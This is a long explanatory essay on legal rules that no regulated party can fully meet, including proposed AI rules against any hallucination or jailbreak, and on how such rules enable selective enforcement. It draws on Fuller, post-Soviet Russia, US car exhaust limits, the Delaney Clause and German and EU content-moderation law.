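# AI rules that no system can fully meet, and the selective enforcement they allow

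## How a rule nobody can meet gives power to the enforcer

An unmeetable rule is one that no regulated party can fully obey with the means available when it applies. Such rules are much older than computers, but several governments have recently written requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) that meet or nearly meet this definition. Read literally, they require that a chatbot never make a false statement, that no user ever bypass a system's safeguards, or that a model's answers show no political slant.

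No current system can deliver this. The large language models behind chatbots generate a new answer each time from patterns in huge amounts of text, so nobody can check all the answers. Developers have made failures rarer, but models still sometimes present a false statement as fact (a hallucination), and users still find prompts that draw out material the safeguards should block (a jailbreak).

If every firm is in breach of a rule, the enforcer decides which ones to fine. Selective enforcement means acting against some violators and not against others in a similar position, and most of it is harmless. No regulator has the staff to pursue every violation, so the law usually lets the regulator choose which ones to pursue. Lawyers call this freedom enforcement discretion, and a regulator who uses it to spend a small budget on the worst offenders is using it well. But an official may want to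 hurt a firm for some other reason, such as its founder's criticism of a minister. A rule that no firm can meet makes this easier than an ordinary rule does, because the official always has a genuine violation to act on and doesn't have to hope that the firm slips up.

Any firm can comply with an AI rule by switching its system off, so no rule is strictly impossible to meet. But a rule that leaves only this option is a ban. If the authority lets nine firms out of ten carry on anyway, its silence works like a licence that it can withdraw whenever it likes.

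### Kinds of unmeetable rule

Some rules are impossible to meet even in principle. Suppose a law requires a chatbot to tell nurses the lethal dose of a medicine but to refuse poisoners. If a nurse and a poisoner send identical messages, the chatbot has no information that distinguishes them, so even a better model couldn't comply. Checking identity cards would help, but it wouldn't detect a nurse who intends to poison someone.

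Other rules are impossible to meet only with present technology. A ban on every successful jailbreak may be one of them, because no developer has built a model that withstands all attempts, though one might. Legislators sometimes set such a standard on purpose to push industry into inventing a way to meet it, a practice called technology forcing. Whether the rule was impossible to meet then depends on when the enforcer acted.

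A third difficulty comes from scale, and here some arithmetic helps. Take a chatbot that gives one forbidden answer per million, and suppose it answers 100 million questions a day:

100,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 100 breaches a day

Under a rule that counts any bad answer as a violation, a developer whose model gives 100 million answers a day and gets 99.9999% of them right can expect 100 violations a day, or 36,500 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day without one is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. To expect only one violation a year, the developer would have to cut the error rate to about one in 36.5 billion. A small firm that uses the same model to serve 1,000 answers a day can expect a violation about once in 1,000 days, and has roughly a 69% chance of going a whole year without one. The large firm is therefore in violation almost every day while the small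 one complies in most years, even though their software is equally safe.

Duties can also conflict, so that a firm could obey each one alone but not all of them together. In Russia around 2000, many regional laws contradicted federal ones, and presidential decrees often contradicted acts of parliament. *Unwritten rules* (Ledeneva, 2001), a study of how Russian business and government worked in practice, cites a deputy prosecutor-general whose office had found 3,273 "illegal acts" by regional governments in six months. An AI company would face the same problem if one country ordered it to keep all conversations for the police and another ordered it to delete the same conversations on request.

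The last type is a duty too vague to test, such as a duty to be "objective" or "responsible" with no measure attached. Such duties don't fit the definition neatly, because a firm may well be complying with them. But the firm can't know whether it is complying until the enforcer announces a view, after the firm has already acted. This gives the enforcer much the same power as a rule nobody can meet.

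Drafters have alternatives to an absolute duty, which requires a result regardless of effort, cost or technical limits. A threshold standard allows a stated rate of failure, a process duty requires steps such as testing or reporting whatever the outcome, and a feasibility clause limits a duty to what is technically possible or reasonable. Drafters can still choose an absolute duty without seeking arbitrary power, because some alternatives have drawbacks. A threshold requires a government to state in writing how many harmful answers it will accept, which is hard to defend when the harm is, for example, instructions for a weapon. A feasibility clause encourages every firm to argue that nothing more was feasible, and the firm nearly always knows more about that than the regulator does.

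### Fuller on commanding the impossible

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic case against impossible laws in *The Morality of Law* (1964, revised 1969). He tells of a King Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. *The Lawlessness of Obamacare*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, retells one attempt, in which Rex is tired of complaints and issues a code that nobody can obey. Subjects must reach the throne within ten seconds of a summons. Coughing or sneezing in front of the king brings ten years in prison. Failing to understand and believe the official doctrine is treason. The subjects come close to revolt and protest that such a command "serves no end but confusion, fear and chaos".

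Fuller draws eight requirements from the eight failures. *Natural Law as Professional Ethics* (Luban, 2000) lists them: laws should be general, public, not retroactive, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey in practice and stable over time, and officials should administer them as announced. Four of these requirements bear on unmeetable AI rules. Vague duties violate the requirement of clarity, conflicting duties violate the requirement of consistency, and the remaining kinds violate the requirement that people be able to obey. Selective enforcement violates the requirement that officials administer laws as announced, because the rule they apply differs from the one they announced.

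Luban explains that, on the usual reading of the book, breaking these requirements produces no law at all, rather than bad law. Many legal theorists accept this, but most reject Fuller's further claim that the requirements are moral ones. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's main opponent, held that they are only principles of effectiveness, and that there are also principles for poisoning people effectively. Luban thinks both camps have misread Fuller. In his view, Fuller was describing the professional ethics of people who make and apply laws, but the critics took him to be making a claim about the moral content of the laws themselves.

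The quarrel matters less here than it might seem, because Fuller's "no law" describes a system that fails completely in one of the eight respects. A single impossible clause in an otherwise workable statute falls far short of that, so a firm has no reason to expect a judge to throw out the clause on Fuller's authority. But Hart's reply helps show that an impossible rule, though poor at steering conduct, may work very well for a ruler who wants submission. Fuller also saw that a law commanding the impossible can serve unlimited power through its very absurdity, because subjects learn from it that the ruler may demand anything and that they must be ready to obey. The Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"* reproduces the passage that states the moral objection. Governing people by rules means treating them as responsible agents who can understand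 a rule, follow it and answer for their failures, and ordering them to do the impossible conveys indifference to all of that.

Fuller thought it was sometimes acceptable to demand more than people can do. Good teachers ask pupils for more than they expect to get, and can then praise whatever the pupils achieve. If a lawmaker does the same, officials must either punish people who could not have done better or ignore violations and reduce respect for the law.

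The argument also does not rule out strict liability (liability without fault). *The Morality of Law* notes that people generally need not answer for accidental injuries their actions cause. Fuller makes an exception for enterprises with foreseeable risks, whose owners can estimate the injuries in advance as an actuarial cost. A company that blasts rock will sooner or later break a neighbour's windows however careful it is. The law can make it pay for the windows without commanding it never to break one, and the company can insure, charge more or find another trade. Gardner, in *Strict Liability in Private Law*, goes further and argues that even blameless actions can have unwelcome moral consequences for whoever performs them. Fuller's serious objection was to strict criminal liability, under which a court can convict someone who took every care.

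A fair test of an AI rule is whether developers can plan for its penalties. If a law makes every developer pay a known sum for each harmful falsehood, the law acts as a price, and developers can plan for it even though the errors may be unavoidable. If the law forbids all falsehoods and the authority then fines one developer in ten, planning is harder because the penalty depends on whom the authority chooses to fine.

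Fuller's distinction between two moralities helps explain how such rules arise. The morality of duty sets the minimum that social life requires, and the morality of aspiration concerns excellence. *The Morality of Law* describes moralists who keep trying to push the dividing line upward until excellence becomes compulsory. "Never state a falsehood" is a fine aspiration for a chatbot, but it becomes an unmeetable rule when written as a duty. Fuller also observes that people judge clear departures from satisfactory performance far more reliably than slight departures from perfection, and that penalties belong where such judgments are reliable. This is a decent argument for threshold standards, though Fuller was not writing about machines.

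### Broad codes and suspended punishment

A rule that people can follow may still shift power towards the enforcer if a great many people break it. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller imagines a legislator who wants to ban ruinous gambling but cannot find wording that leaves out a friendly card game. The legislator is tempted to ban all gambling and let the prosecutor pick out the harmful cases. Lawyers call this "selective enforcement", which Fuller regards as a euphemism for a practice that is already pervasive and would be dangerous to extend.

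Stuntz (2001), an American scholar of criminal law, argues in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* that American criminal law as a whole has gone this way. He thinks it is closer to the truth to say that punishment drives the law than that the law determines who is punished. In his view, the definitions of crimes serve mainly "to empower prosecutors, who are the criminal justice system's real lawmakers", and anyone who reads the code to learn what conduct leads to a prison term "will be seriously misled". This can happen without anyone plotting it, because legislators look tough when they add a crime and seldom gain anything by repealing one, while prosecutors find convictions and guilty pleas easier to obtain under a broader code.

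The comparison with AI rules is imperfect in two ways. First, a citizen can obey most American criminal statutes individually, and criminal law is broad because there are so many of them. Second, prosecutors choose among millions of mostly anonymous people, whereas only a handful of companies make frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. An official who supervises ten companies knows each by name and knows which have been helpful.

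Russia in the 1990s comes nearer to the pure case. Before the tax reforms of around 2000, Ledeneva reports, the nominal rates of all taxes together often came to more than 100% of a firm's revenues. No honest business could pay that and survive. In Ledeneva's account, incoherent or excessive rules force almost everyone into some violation. The state can therefore find anybody guilty of something, but it cannot punish everybody, so it punishes selectively, by criteria from outside the law. For everyone else the punishment is "suspended", meaning the authorities can still impose it at any moment. People learn to watch the unwritten rules more closely than the written ones, because breaking an unwritten rule is what triggers enforcement of a written one.

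Ledeneva also gives some idea of what bankers and industrialists had to pay to stay in favour. According to The Moscow Times, which the study cites, senior officials would telephone them to ask for large donations whenever the government faced an unexpected expense, and donors who asked why could be pressured to hand over shares. The tax police, the fire brigade and the sanitation department could each find a violation against those who fell out of favour.

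The evidence is a mixture of press reports, interviews and other scholars' work, and it is stronger on how the practices worked than on individual cases. Ledeneva compares the media owner Vladimir Gusinskii, the first "selected" victim of a campaign against oligarchs in 2000, with Roman Abramovich, who in the same period completed without hindrance a merger that controlled three-quarters of Russian aluminium. The contrast suggests selective enforcement, but it does not show that the two men had broken the same rules to the same degree. Non-enforcement was also useful, because an economy with taxes above 100% functioned only when nobody applied them in full. Russians had a saying that non-observance made up for the imperfection of the laws.

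openDemocracy's *Switch on, switch off* describes how such a system leaves Russian agencies with no interest in reducing violations, because each violation gives officials a chance to bargain. In its example, the traffic police do not care who broke the highway code or how badly. Drivers who insist on keeping to the rules, or on changing them, start to look odd.

### What good standing is worth: an illustration

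A small model shows why a firm in this position might stop spending on compliance. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it measures no real regulator. Write a firm's expected penalty for a year as

expected penalty = v(e) × q(e, s) × F

where v is the chance that the firm breaks the rule, e is its compliance effort, q is the chance that the enforcer pursues it once it is in breach, s is its standing with the enforcer, and F is the fine.

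If a rule can be met, a firm that makes enough effort brings v down to zero. The whole product is then zero whatever the values of q and s, so the firm pays nothing even if the regulator detests it. Ordinary rules protect unpopular people in this way.

If the rule can't be met, v = 1 at every level of effort the firm can afford. The expected penalty is then q(e, s) × F, and the firm's incentive to make an effort depends on how the enforcer picks its targets. If q depends only on standing, spending another million on safety doesn't reduce the expected fine, but spending it on good relations with the enforcer may reduce it a lot. If the enforcer goes after the worst offenders instead, q falls as effort rises, which restores the incentive even though every firm is still in breach.

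Suppose ten firms are all breaking a rule, and each year the enforcer fines one of them $100 million. The firms' expected penalties for the year always add up to $100 million, and the method of selection only determines how the firms split that total. If the enforcer draws lots, each firm has a 10% chance of being fined and an expected penalty of $10 million, and it can't change either by trying harder to comply or by winning the enforcer's favour.

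Suppose next that the enforcer spares its friends and draws lots among the rest. The first firm to win an exemption saves $10 million, and the other nine now face $11.1 million each. Once five firms have exemptions, the remaining five face $20 million each. When only two firms are left without one, each faces $50 million, so the next exemption is worth that much. Each exemption makes the next one more valuable, so even a firm that dislikes seeking favour has a growing reason to do it.

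Finally, suppose each firm's chance of being the target is proportional to its number of bad answers. A firm that halves its bad answers while the other firms' numbers stay the same lowers its chance from 10% to about 5.3% (0.5 ÷ 9.5). This saves it about $4.7 million, so the improvement is worth making if it costs less than that.

| How the enforcer picks its one case | First firm to halve its errors saves | First firm to win favour saves |
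|---|---|---|
| By lot | nothing | nothing |
| By standing alone | nothing | $10 million |
| In proportion to errors | $4.7 million | nothing |

The model leaves out customers and lawsuits, which also punish bad answers, so effort rarely earns nothing at all. A fine that grew with the number of errors would restore some incentive, though only for firms without an exemption. Pursuing the firms with the most known errors can tempt firms to hide errors instead of preventing them. Standing and effort are also less separate in practice than in the formula. A regulator may think well of a firm precisely because it tests carefully and reports its own failures, and going easy on such a firm is sensible policy. Standing does damage when a firm earns it by means unrelated to the rule. That firm's duty to follow the rule then loses its force, as the duty to vote does for a voter in *The Morality of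 Law* who knows that nobody will count the ballot.

### Four questions for any case

An outsider can seldom see an enforcer's motives. Four questions deal with things that leave more of a trace.

1. Could anyone comply? The answer depends on the means available on the day the enforcer acted, at a cost that a working business could bear. If even one comparable firm met the rule, it was demanding and not unmeetable.

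2. Who chose the target? It might have been a minister, an independent agency, a court or a member of the public with a complaint. It also matters whether the chooser followed a published method, since a lottery or a fixed formula leaves little room for favour.

3. Did severity explain the choice? This calls for a comparison with the firms that the enforcer left alone, and information about them is often missing (courts, which have their own tests for selective enforcement, run into the same gap). Error rates are a better guide than totals, because the biggest service will nearly always have the most breaches.

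4. Could the target cure the breach? Sometimes a firm can end the penalty by repairing its product. Sometimes no repair will do, and sometimes the penalty ends when the firm gives way on a matter that has nothing to do with the violation. In that last case the rule was probably serving as leverage, however real the violation.

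## Car exhaust limits and the US ban on cancer-causing food additives

Congress wrote two absolute duties into American law that had very different results. The Clean Air Act of 1970 told carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by about 90% within five or six years. No company knew how to do it, but by the early 1980s new cars met most of the limits. The Delaney Clause of 1958 barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The agencies that had to apply it came to think that it covered some substances that posed no real danger, and they tried for years to avoid banning them.

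### Forcing the car industry

Before 1970, federal exhaust standards could require only what existing technology could do. They achieved little, since a rule limited to what is already feasible gives companies little reason to find out what more they could do. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the appeals court case that tested the 1970 law, Judge Leventhal (1973) quotes the health secretary's 1967 testimony that the technology tended to "meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls.

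On the last day of 1970, Congress stopped tying exhaust limits to available technology. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the first two limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, measured on a standard test, for the first 50,000 miles of a car's life. Legislators said openly that the law was meant to force carmakers to develop new technology.

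Nobody could meet the limits at the time. By the spring of 1972 the EPA had data on 500 test vehicles from carmakers and parts suppliers. Only one met both limits, and none had run the full 50,000 miles.

The law offered one way out. A manufacturer could ask the EPA for a single one-year suspension, and the agency then had 60 days to hold a public hearing and decide. It could say yes only if four things were true:

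1. The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health.
2. The company had made every good-faith effort to comply.
3. The company had shown that effective technology was not available in time.
4. A study by the National Academy of Sciences, along with any other information the EPA had, did not indicate otherwise.

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors all applied, and in May 1972 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused all of them. The Academy had found that the technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger companies might possibly manage by 1975. Ruckelshaus relied on a forecast. EPA staff took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a factor for wear:

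50,000-mile emissions = 4,000-mile emissions × deterioration factor

The result depended almost entirely on this deterioration factor. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA used an average of 0.80, which implies that the controls would improve with age. The Academy had used 2.5. For a hypothetical car that emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor predicts 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, below the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's predicts 0.75, nearly twice the limit. Leventhal complained that the agency never explained why there should be no deterioration.

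George Allen, an EPA enforcement official, had argued against suspending the limits because the agency could still relax them in 1975 if nobody could meet them, whereas it would be too late to reinstate them if it suspended them and the technology then turned up. The court saw a danger in waiting. The EPA could in theory shut the industry down, but everyone knew it never would, because about one American job in seven depended on cars. It was more likely to relax the limits at the last minute to whatever level the slowest big company could reach.

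Ford would then have suffered for its apparent technical lead over General Motors, which had committed to a different kind of catalyst. Cars with strong emission controls cost more and drove worse, so a company that had tooled up for the strict limit would have had to sell them against dirtier cars that drove better. In the last section's illustration, effort only failed to lower a firm's expected fine, but here it would also have lost the firm customers.

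The court was equally wary of helping one company alone. International Harvester said its light trucks could not meet the limits and asked for a suspension that would apply only to itself. The EPA's lawyers replied that the company could then sell cheaper and better-performing trucks than competitors who had complied. The judges solved this by reading the law as covering only passenger cars, which exempted every manufacturer's light trucks from the 1975 limits.

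In February 1973 the court sent the main question back to the EPA, and in April Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay and set looser interim limits. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year still had catalytic converters, canisters in the exhaust pipe whose metal coating helps burn off leftover fuel and carbon monoxide. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA had helped make its own rule achievable by ordering that petrol with almost no lead be widely on sale by July 1974.

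The EPA and Congress each delayed the limits further. Under amendments of 1977, the hydrocarbon limit applied from 1980 models, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit from 1981 models, six years late. Some models got carbon monoxide waivers for a little longer. Congress also replaced the original nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams per mile with a limit of 1.0 gram from 1981.

It is hard to say how much of this the law caused. The Academy estimated that the limits for 1974 cars already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars. Congress had also hoped for new kinds of engine, but the companies mostly added a converter to the old kind. Still, earlier standards based on existing technology had brought only slow progress.

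The law left little room for selective enforcement. A company could find out on a test bench whether its car met the limit, without guessing at an official's opinion, and its competitors faced the same limit and deadline. The government postponed the deadline several times, but each time before the limit took effect, so no company was in breach while it waited for an extension. A company that wanted more time had to hand over its data, and the EPA had to give reasons that a court could review. Leventhal argued that a narrow "safety valve" of this sort makes it easier to hold firm on the rule itself.

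The forecasts still left the EPA some discretion. General Motors had no test cars with the preferred converter, so the agency took GM's cars without converters and predicted how they would perform with one, relying mainly on Ford's experience. An official who wanted to favour or hurt a company could have done so through the choice of method. Nothing in the case suggests that anyone did, and the method became known because the agency had to publish it.

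### A ban that grew with the laboratory

The Delaney Clause is named after James Delaney, a congressman from New York. The 1958 version covers food additives, and a nearly identical 1960 version covers colourings. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that a substance causes cancer in people or animals, it must treat the substance as unsafe, whatever the dose and however small the risk.

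Most food companies could comply with the ban by using a different ingredient, so for them the rule was strict but seldom impossible to meet. The FDA had the harder duty, since it had to ban any additive that tests found to cause cancer.

Arthur Flemming, the health secretary in 1960, defended the absolute rule by telling Congress that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a cancer-causing substance. The clause let scientists judge whether a substance caused cancer, but Flemming thought they had no reliable basis for exercising judgement beyond that. If the science improved, he said, the government would ask Congress for discretion.

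As the science improved, researchers identified more carcinogens. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, Judge Williams (1987) repeats an industry association's count of four known human carcinogens in 1958, and 37 by 1978 along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The association's list included vitamins C and D. An exception to the ban lets farmers give some carcinogenic drugs to livestock as long as no residue turns up in the meat. The Justice Department (1995) advised that the FDA could not declare "no residue" when a test had detected a residue of carcinogenic concern, even at a level that posed no significant risk. A more sensitive test can therefore make the same meat unlawful. A rule against all jailbreaks would likewise get harder to meet as testers got better at finding them.

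The clause led to its first major conflict in 1977, when the FDA moved to ban saccharin because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and dieters and diabetics protested. Congress blocked the ban for 18 months, required a warning label, and then kept renewing the arrangement. It left the clause unchanged for all less popular substances.

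In 1986 the FDA tried to make an exception on its own. It approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that it had found to cause cancer in laboratory animals. A scientific panel had put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA proposed to disregard any risk below one in a million. For comparison, the court that reviewed the approvals cited an estimate that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a mould toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk.

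The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. Williams accepted that the risks were trivial and ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". The adjacent provision gave the agency wide discretion over every other hazard, so the lack of any in this clause looked deliberate. The FDA also argued that a dye could give animals cancer in the ordinary sense without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense. The court rejected this argument because it would have let the agency undo the rule by redefining what triggered it.

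The court acknowledged that a ban meant to protect people could expose them to more risk. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk may switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way and carries a one-in-10-million risk, which is twice as high. Williams thought that only Congress could fix this. The industry association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Justice Department opposed the request in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*, a brief for the federal agencies that had just lost. The Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

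The EPA lost a similar case, *Les v. Reilly*, in 1992. It had refused to withdraw permission for certain pesticides because it considered their cancer risk negligible, and the appeals court held that the clause allowed no exception for negligible risk. This time the ruling affected ordinary farming, and Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which removed pesticide residues from the clause and put them under a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". Food additives and colourings remained under the clause.

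One of those colourings was Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. The FDA's *Color Additives; Denial of Petition for Listing of FD&C Red No. 3* (1990) denied approval for its use in cosmetics and in medicines applied to the skin, because it had caused thyroid tumours in rats. Removing the dye's 1969 approval for food required a separate decision, so American companies could still use it in cakes after 1990, though no longer in lipstick.

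In 1992 the FDA announced that it would end the food uses as well, but it then took no action. *FD&C Red No. 3*, a page on the FDA's website, attributes this to the resources the work would have required. Ingredients Network, a trade publication, quotes a spokesperson as saying instead that the rat studies had raised no safety concerns about people. Both are sensible reasons for an agency to spend its time elsewhere, but the clause makes no exception for either, and food companies were relying on the FDA's inaction for more than thirty years.

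A 2022 petition from a coalition led by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, ended the wait. In its reply, in the Federal Register (2025), the FDA agreed with much of the scientific case against the ban it was imposing. The tumours appeared in male rats but not in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. They seem to come from a hormonal effect to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. The highest human intake the agency could estimate was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while male rats showed no such effect at 35.8 milligrams. The FDA concluded that the dye met the ordinary safety standard but that the agency had to revoke the approval "as a matter of law". Food manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug makers have a year longer.

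FDA (2025), the public statement accompanying the order, mentions that the agency had removed certain synthetic flavourings under the clause in 2018, also after a petition. In both cases outsiders chose the target, and the FDA could refuse them only by disputing that the substance caused cancer in animals. This protects companies from an official with a grudge but not from a campaign group with a good lawyer, and it gives nobody a reason to start with the worst risks. Congress exempted saccharin because people wanted it, and a lawsuit ended the approval of two dyes whose risks were tiny.

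The FDA still uses the clause. On November 9, 2026, it announced two more sets of revocations (FDA, 2026). *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (Food Safety Magazine, 2026) reports that they cover certain uses of three solvents, and that the agency cited both the clause and industry's abandonment of uses. Consumer groups complain that technicalities still leave a way for carcinogens to enter food, according to Zimmerman's *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production* (2026).

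### Do strict rules mean fewer rules?

An agency that dislikes the consequences of a strict law can also respond by writing few rules under it. In a 1981 magazine article, *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, the policy analyst John Mendeloff argued that this was happening with toxic chemicals in the United States. He thought that the few existing standards were often too strict and that this was one reason there were so few.

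The best example is section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covered hazardous air pollutants other than the common ones. It required the EPA to protect health "with an ample margin of safety" and without regard to cost. For a carcinogen, that might mean no emissions at all, which would close whole industries. By 1981 the EPA had regulated four pollutants: asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride. It had formally listed three more and was studying another 36, with no rules imminent. The agency took almost three years to set a standard for vinyl chloride after learning that the chemical caused cancer in people. According to David Doniger, cited in the article, the EPA wanted neither to defy the law's literal meaning nor to shut the industries down.

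The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had covered 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding that set no exposure limits. The government's research institute had recommended more than 30 other new or tighter limits that OSHA had not taken up. Until the Reagan administration, OSHA usually sought the strictest standard that courts would uphold. Each standard therefore needed a great deal of evidence, and industry challenged nearly all the major ones. The exception was a 1977 limit on acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, which OSHA had made less strict than was technically possible.

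The last part of a reduction also tends to cost the most. Mendeloff cites estimates of $18.9 million for each cancer death averted by OSHA's benzene standard and $20.2 million for arsenic, against less than $200,000 for asbestos. Mendeloff proposes regulating more substances less strictly, for instance by cutting exposure to five substances a year by 50% instead of one by 95%. Suppose that each of five chemicals kills 100 people a year and that deaths fall in proportion to exposure. One strict standard would save 95 lives a year, while five moderate ones would save 250.

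If this is right, much of the selection happens before enforcement begins. The maker of a regulated chemical faces a severe limit, while the maker of an equally dangerous one still under study faces none and so has a strong incentive to prolong the study.

The article calls the argument strong in concept but says that "a much weaker empirical case" supports the claim that strictness had deprived the country of substantial health benefits. The agencies were young, short of good staff and often waiting for better data, any of which could explain a low count.

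In *On the Costs and Benefits of Aggressive Judicial Review of Agency Action*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1989) argues that the courts' literal reading of the Delaney Clause had imposed serious costs and produced fewer health improvements, partly because companies replace weak carcinogens with more dangerous substances. Mendeloff, by contrast, worried about agencies that put off applying the strict rule.

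The same essay gives defenders of strict statutes one of their better replies. It credits lawsuits with bringing about controls on DDT, airborne lead, asbestos, beryllium and mercury. The last three were among the four pollutants that the EPA had regulated under section 112. Without a firm duty in the statute, plaintiffs would have had much less to hold the agency to. Sunstein admits that such examples are "little more than anecdotes", so neither side had much more than a plausible story and some supporting cases.

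Defenders of strict standards can also point to car exhaust limits, where feasible standards came first and did little. Mendeloff reports that labour and environmental groups could argue that a slow series of strict standards protects more people in the long run than a quick series of mild ones. According to the article, this argument seems to depend on new hazards eventually ceasing to appear, and on a life saved decades from now counting about as much as one saved today.

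In 1990 Congress rewrote section 112, under which the EPA had regulated only seven pollutants in twenty years. The new version listed 189 and told the agency to start with limits based on what the cleanest existing plants already achieved. The EPA issued dozens of standards over the next decade or so. This comes close to a test of Mendeloff's thesis and fits it well, although the new law also set deadlines, which may have sped up the EPA's work as much as the milder limits did.

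## Removing illegal posts in Germany and the European Union

A German law of 2017 gave social networks deadlines for removing illegal posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which largely replaced the German law in 2024, has no fixed deadline. It requires the biggest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. As in the 1990 rewrite of America's law on toxic air pollutants, legislators replaced a demand that looked absolute with one that companies had a better chance of meeting.

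### Why platforms can't remove only the illegal posts

Perfect removal would mean taking down every illegal post and leaving up every legal one. A large platform handles too many posts to achieve this, and a busy chatbot has the same problem with volume. Legality also depends on context. In Germany a swastika is usually illegal as propaganda but legal in a history lesson, and a moderator who sees only the picture can't always tell which it is.

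Judges also disagree about which posts are illegal, even though they have far more time to decide. In 2019 a Berlin court held that none of 22 abusive Facebook comments about the politician Renate Künast was unlawful. Berlin judges later ruled that 12 of them were, and in December 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court set aside the ruling on the other ten.

With any given software, a platform that wants to miss fewer illegal posts has to accept more wrongful removals. Suppose a platform gets 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 are illegal. Its software scores each post for how likely it is to be illegal and removes everything above a cut-off. With invented error rates, two possible cut-offs give these daily results:

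| Cut-off | Illegal posts removed | Illegal posts missed | Legal posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 95% of illegal posts, removes 1% of legal ones) | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 |
| High (catches 70% of illegal posts, removes 0.01% of legal ones) | 7,000 | 3,000 | 999 |

At the low cut-off, about 91% of removals are mistakes, even though the software wrongly removes only 1% of legal posts, because there are 999 legal posts for every illegal one. Better software could remove fewer legal posts and miss fewer illegal ones, but somebody would still have to choose the cut-off.

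Platforms' published figures are a poor guide to these errors. Under the DSA, platforms report how many moderation decisions they made, how many users complained and how often they reversed a decision. If 2% of the users who lost posts at the low cut-off appealed and half of them won, the platform would report about 2,200 appeals and 1,100 reversals. It would have reversed 1% of its removals, although 91% were wrong, and the 500 illegal posts it missed would not appear in the figures. Appeal figures therefore can't show whether a regulator has picked the worst platform.

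In *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019), Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argues on the site that nobody can moderate content well at scale. Some people will object when their posts are removed, and others will object when posts that expose them to harassment stay up. Moderators must also apply general rules to disputed cases, often without the full context. Masnick accepts that platforms could do better and does not conclude that they should give up, but he criticizes politicians and journalists who expect a standard that is "simply impossible to reach".

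Part of this argument is that tastes differ, so no policy will please everyone. That part matters less for illegal posts, because a court can eventually decide whether a post is legal. The rest of the argument still applies, because a platform must act long before a court rules.

In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek also starts from the fact that error is inevitable. Douek describes a move away from treating each post as a question of individual rights. On this view, it is better to ask what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. A regulator who agreed might want a low cut-off for removing images of child abuse and a high one for removing insults to politicians. The drawback is that a reasonable overall error rate doesn't help the person whose case the platform got wrong.

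### Deadlines and fines in Germany

The German law is the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG. The bill put to the German parliament in 2017 described unchecked hate crime online as a great danger to peaceful coexistence in a free society. It also mentioned criminal false news, after the American election campaign. The government had reason to think some networks could do much better, because in a monitoring exercise early that year YouTube deleted 90% of the illegal posts that users reported, while Facebook deleted 39% and Twitter 1%.

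The law applied to networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. After a complaint, a network had to remove a "manifestly unlawful" post within 24 hours and other illegal posts generally within seven days. It could take longer than seven days if, for example, a post's legality depended on whether a factual claim was true. Networks did not have to search for unreported illegal posts, which made the task much smaller. Fines could reach €50 million.

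The law set no fine for removing a legal post, so a cautious network had good reason to delete any post that might be illegal. The law professor Bernd Holznagel warned the Bundestag of this before it voted. In its comments on the draft guidelines for fines, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der NetzDG-Bußgeldleitlinien* (2017), the technology industry association Bitkom added that unclear rules made the problem worse. How often networks removed legal posts for this reason is uncertain. The internet industry association eco shared the worry but pointed out that an evaluation for the justice ministry had lacked the data to assess it.

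In practice the duty was less strict than its deadlines. The offence was failing to run a proper complaints procedure, and the final guidelines of March 2018 did not penalise networks for single or passing mistakes. A fine over deletions required "systemic failure" with "persistent violations", as the German business blog Basic Thinking (2019) explained. The Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, was also supposed to get a court to rule that the posts were illegal before relying on them. These limits were close to what Douek recommends, except that "systemic" was not tied to a particular error rate.

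The head of the Federal Office for Justice said in May 2019 that more than 70 proceedings against networks were under way, but few led to well-known fines. On July 3, 2019, the office fined Facebook €2 million for an inadequate transparency report (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). Facebook had counted mainly the complaints made on a special, hard-to-find form and had left out many made through its ordinary reporting button.

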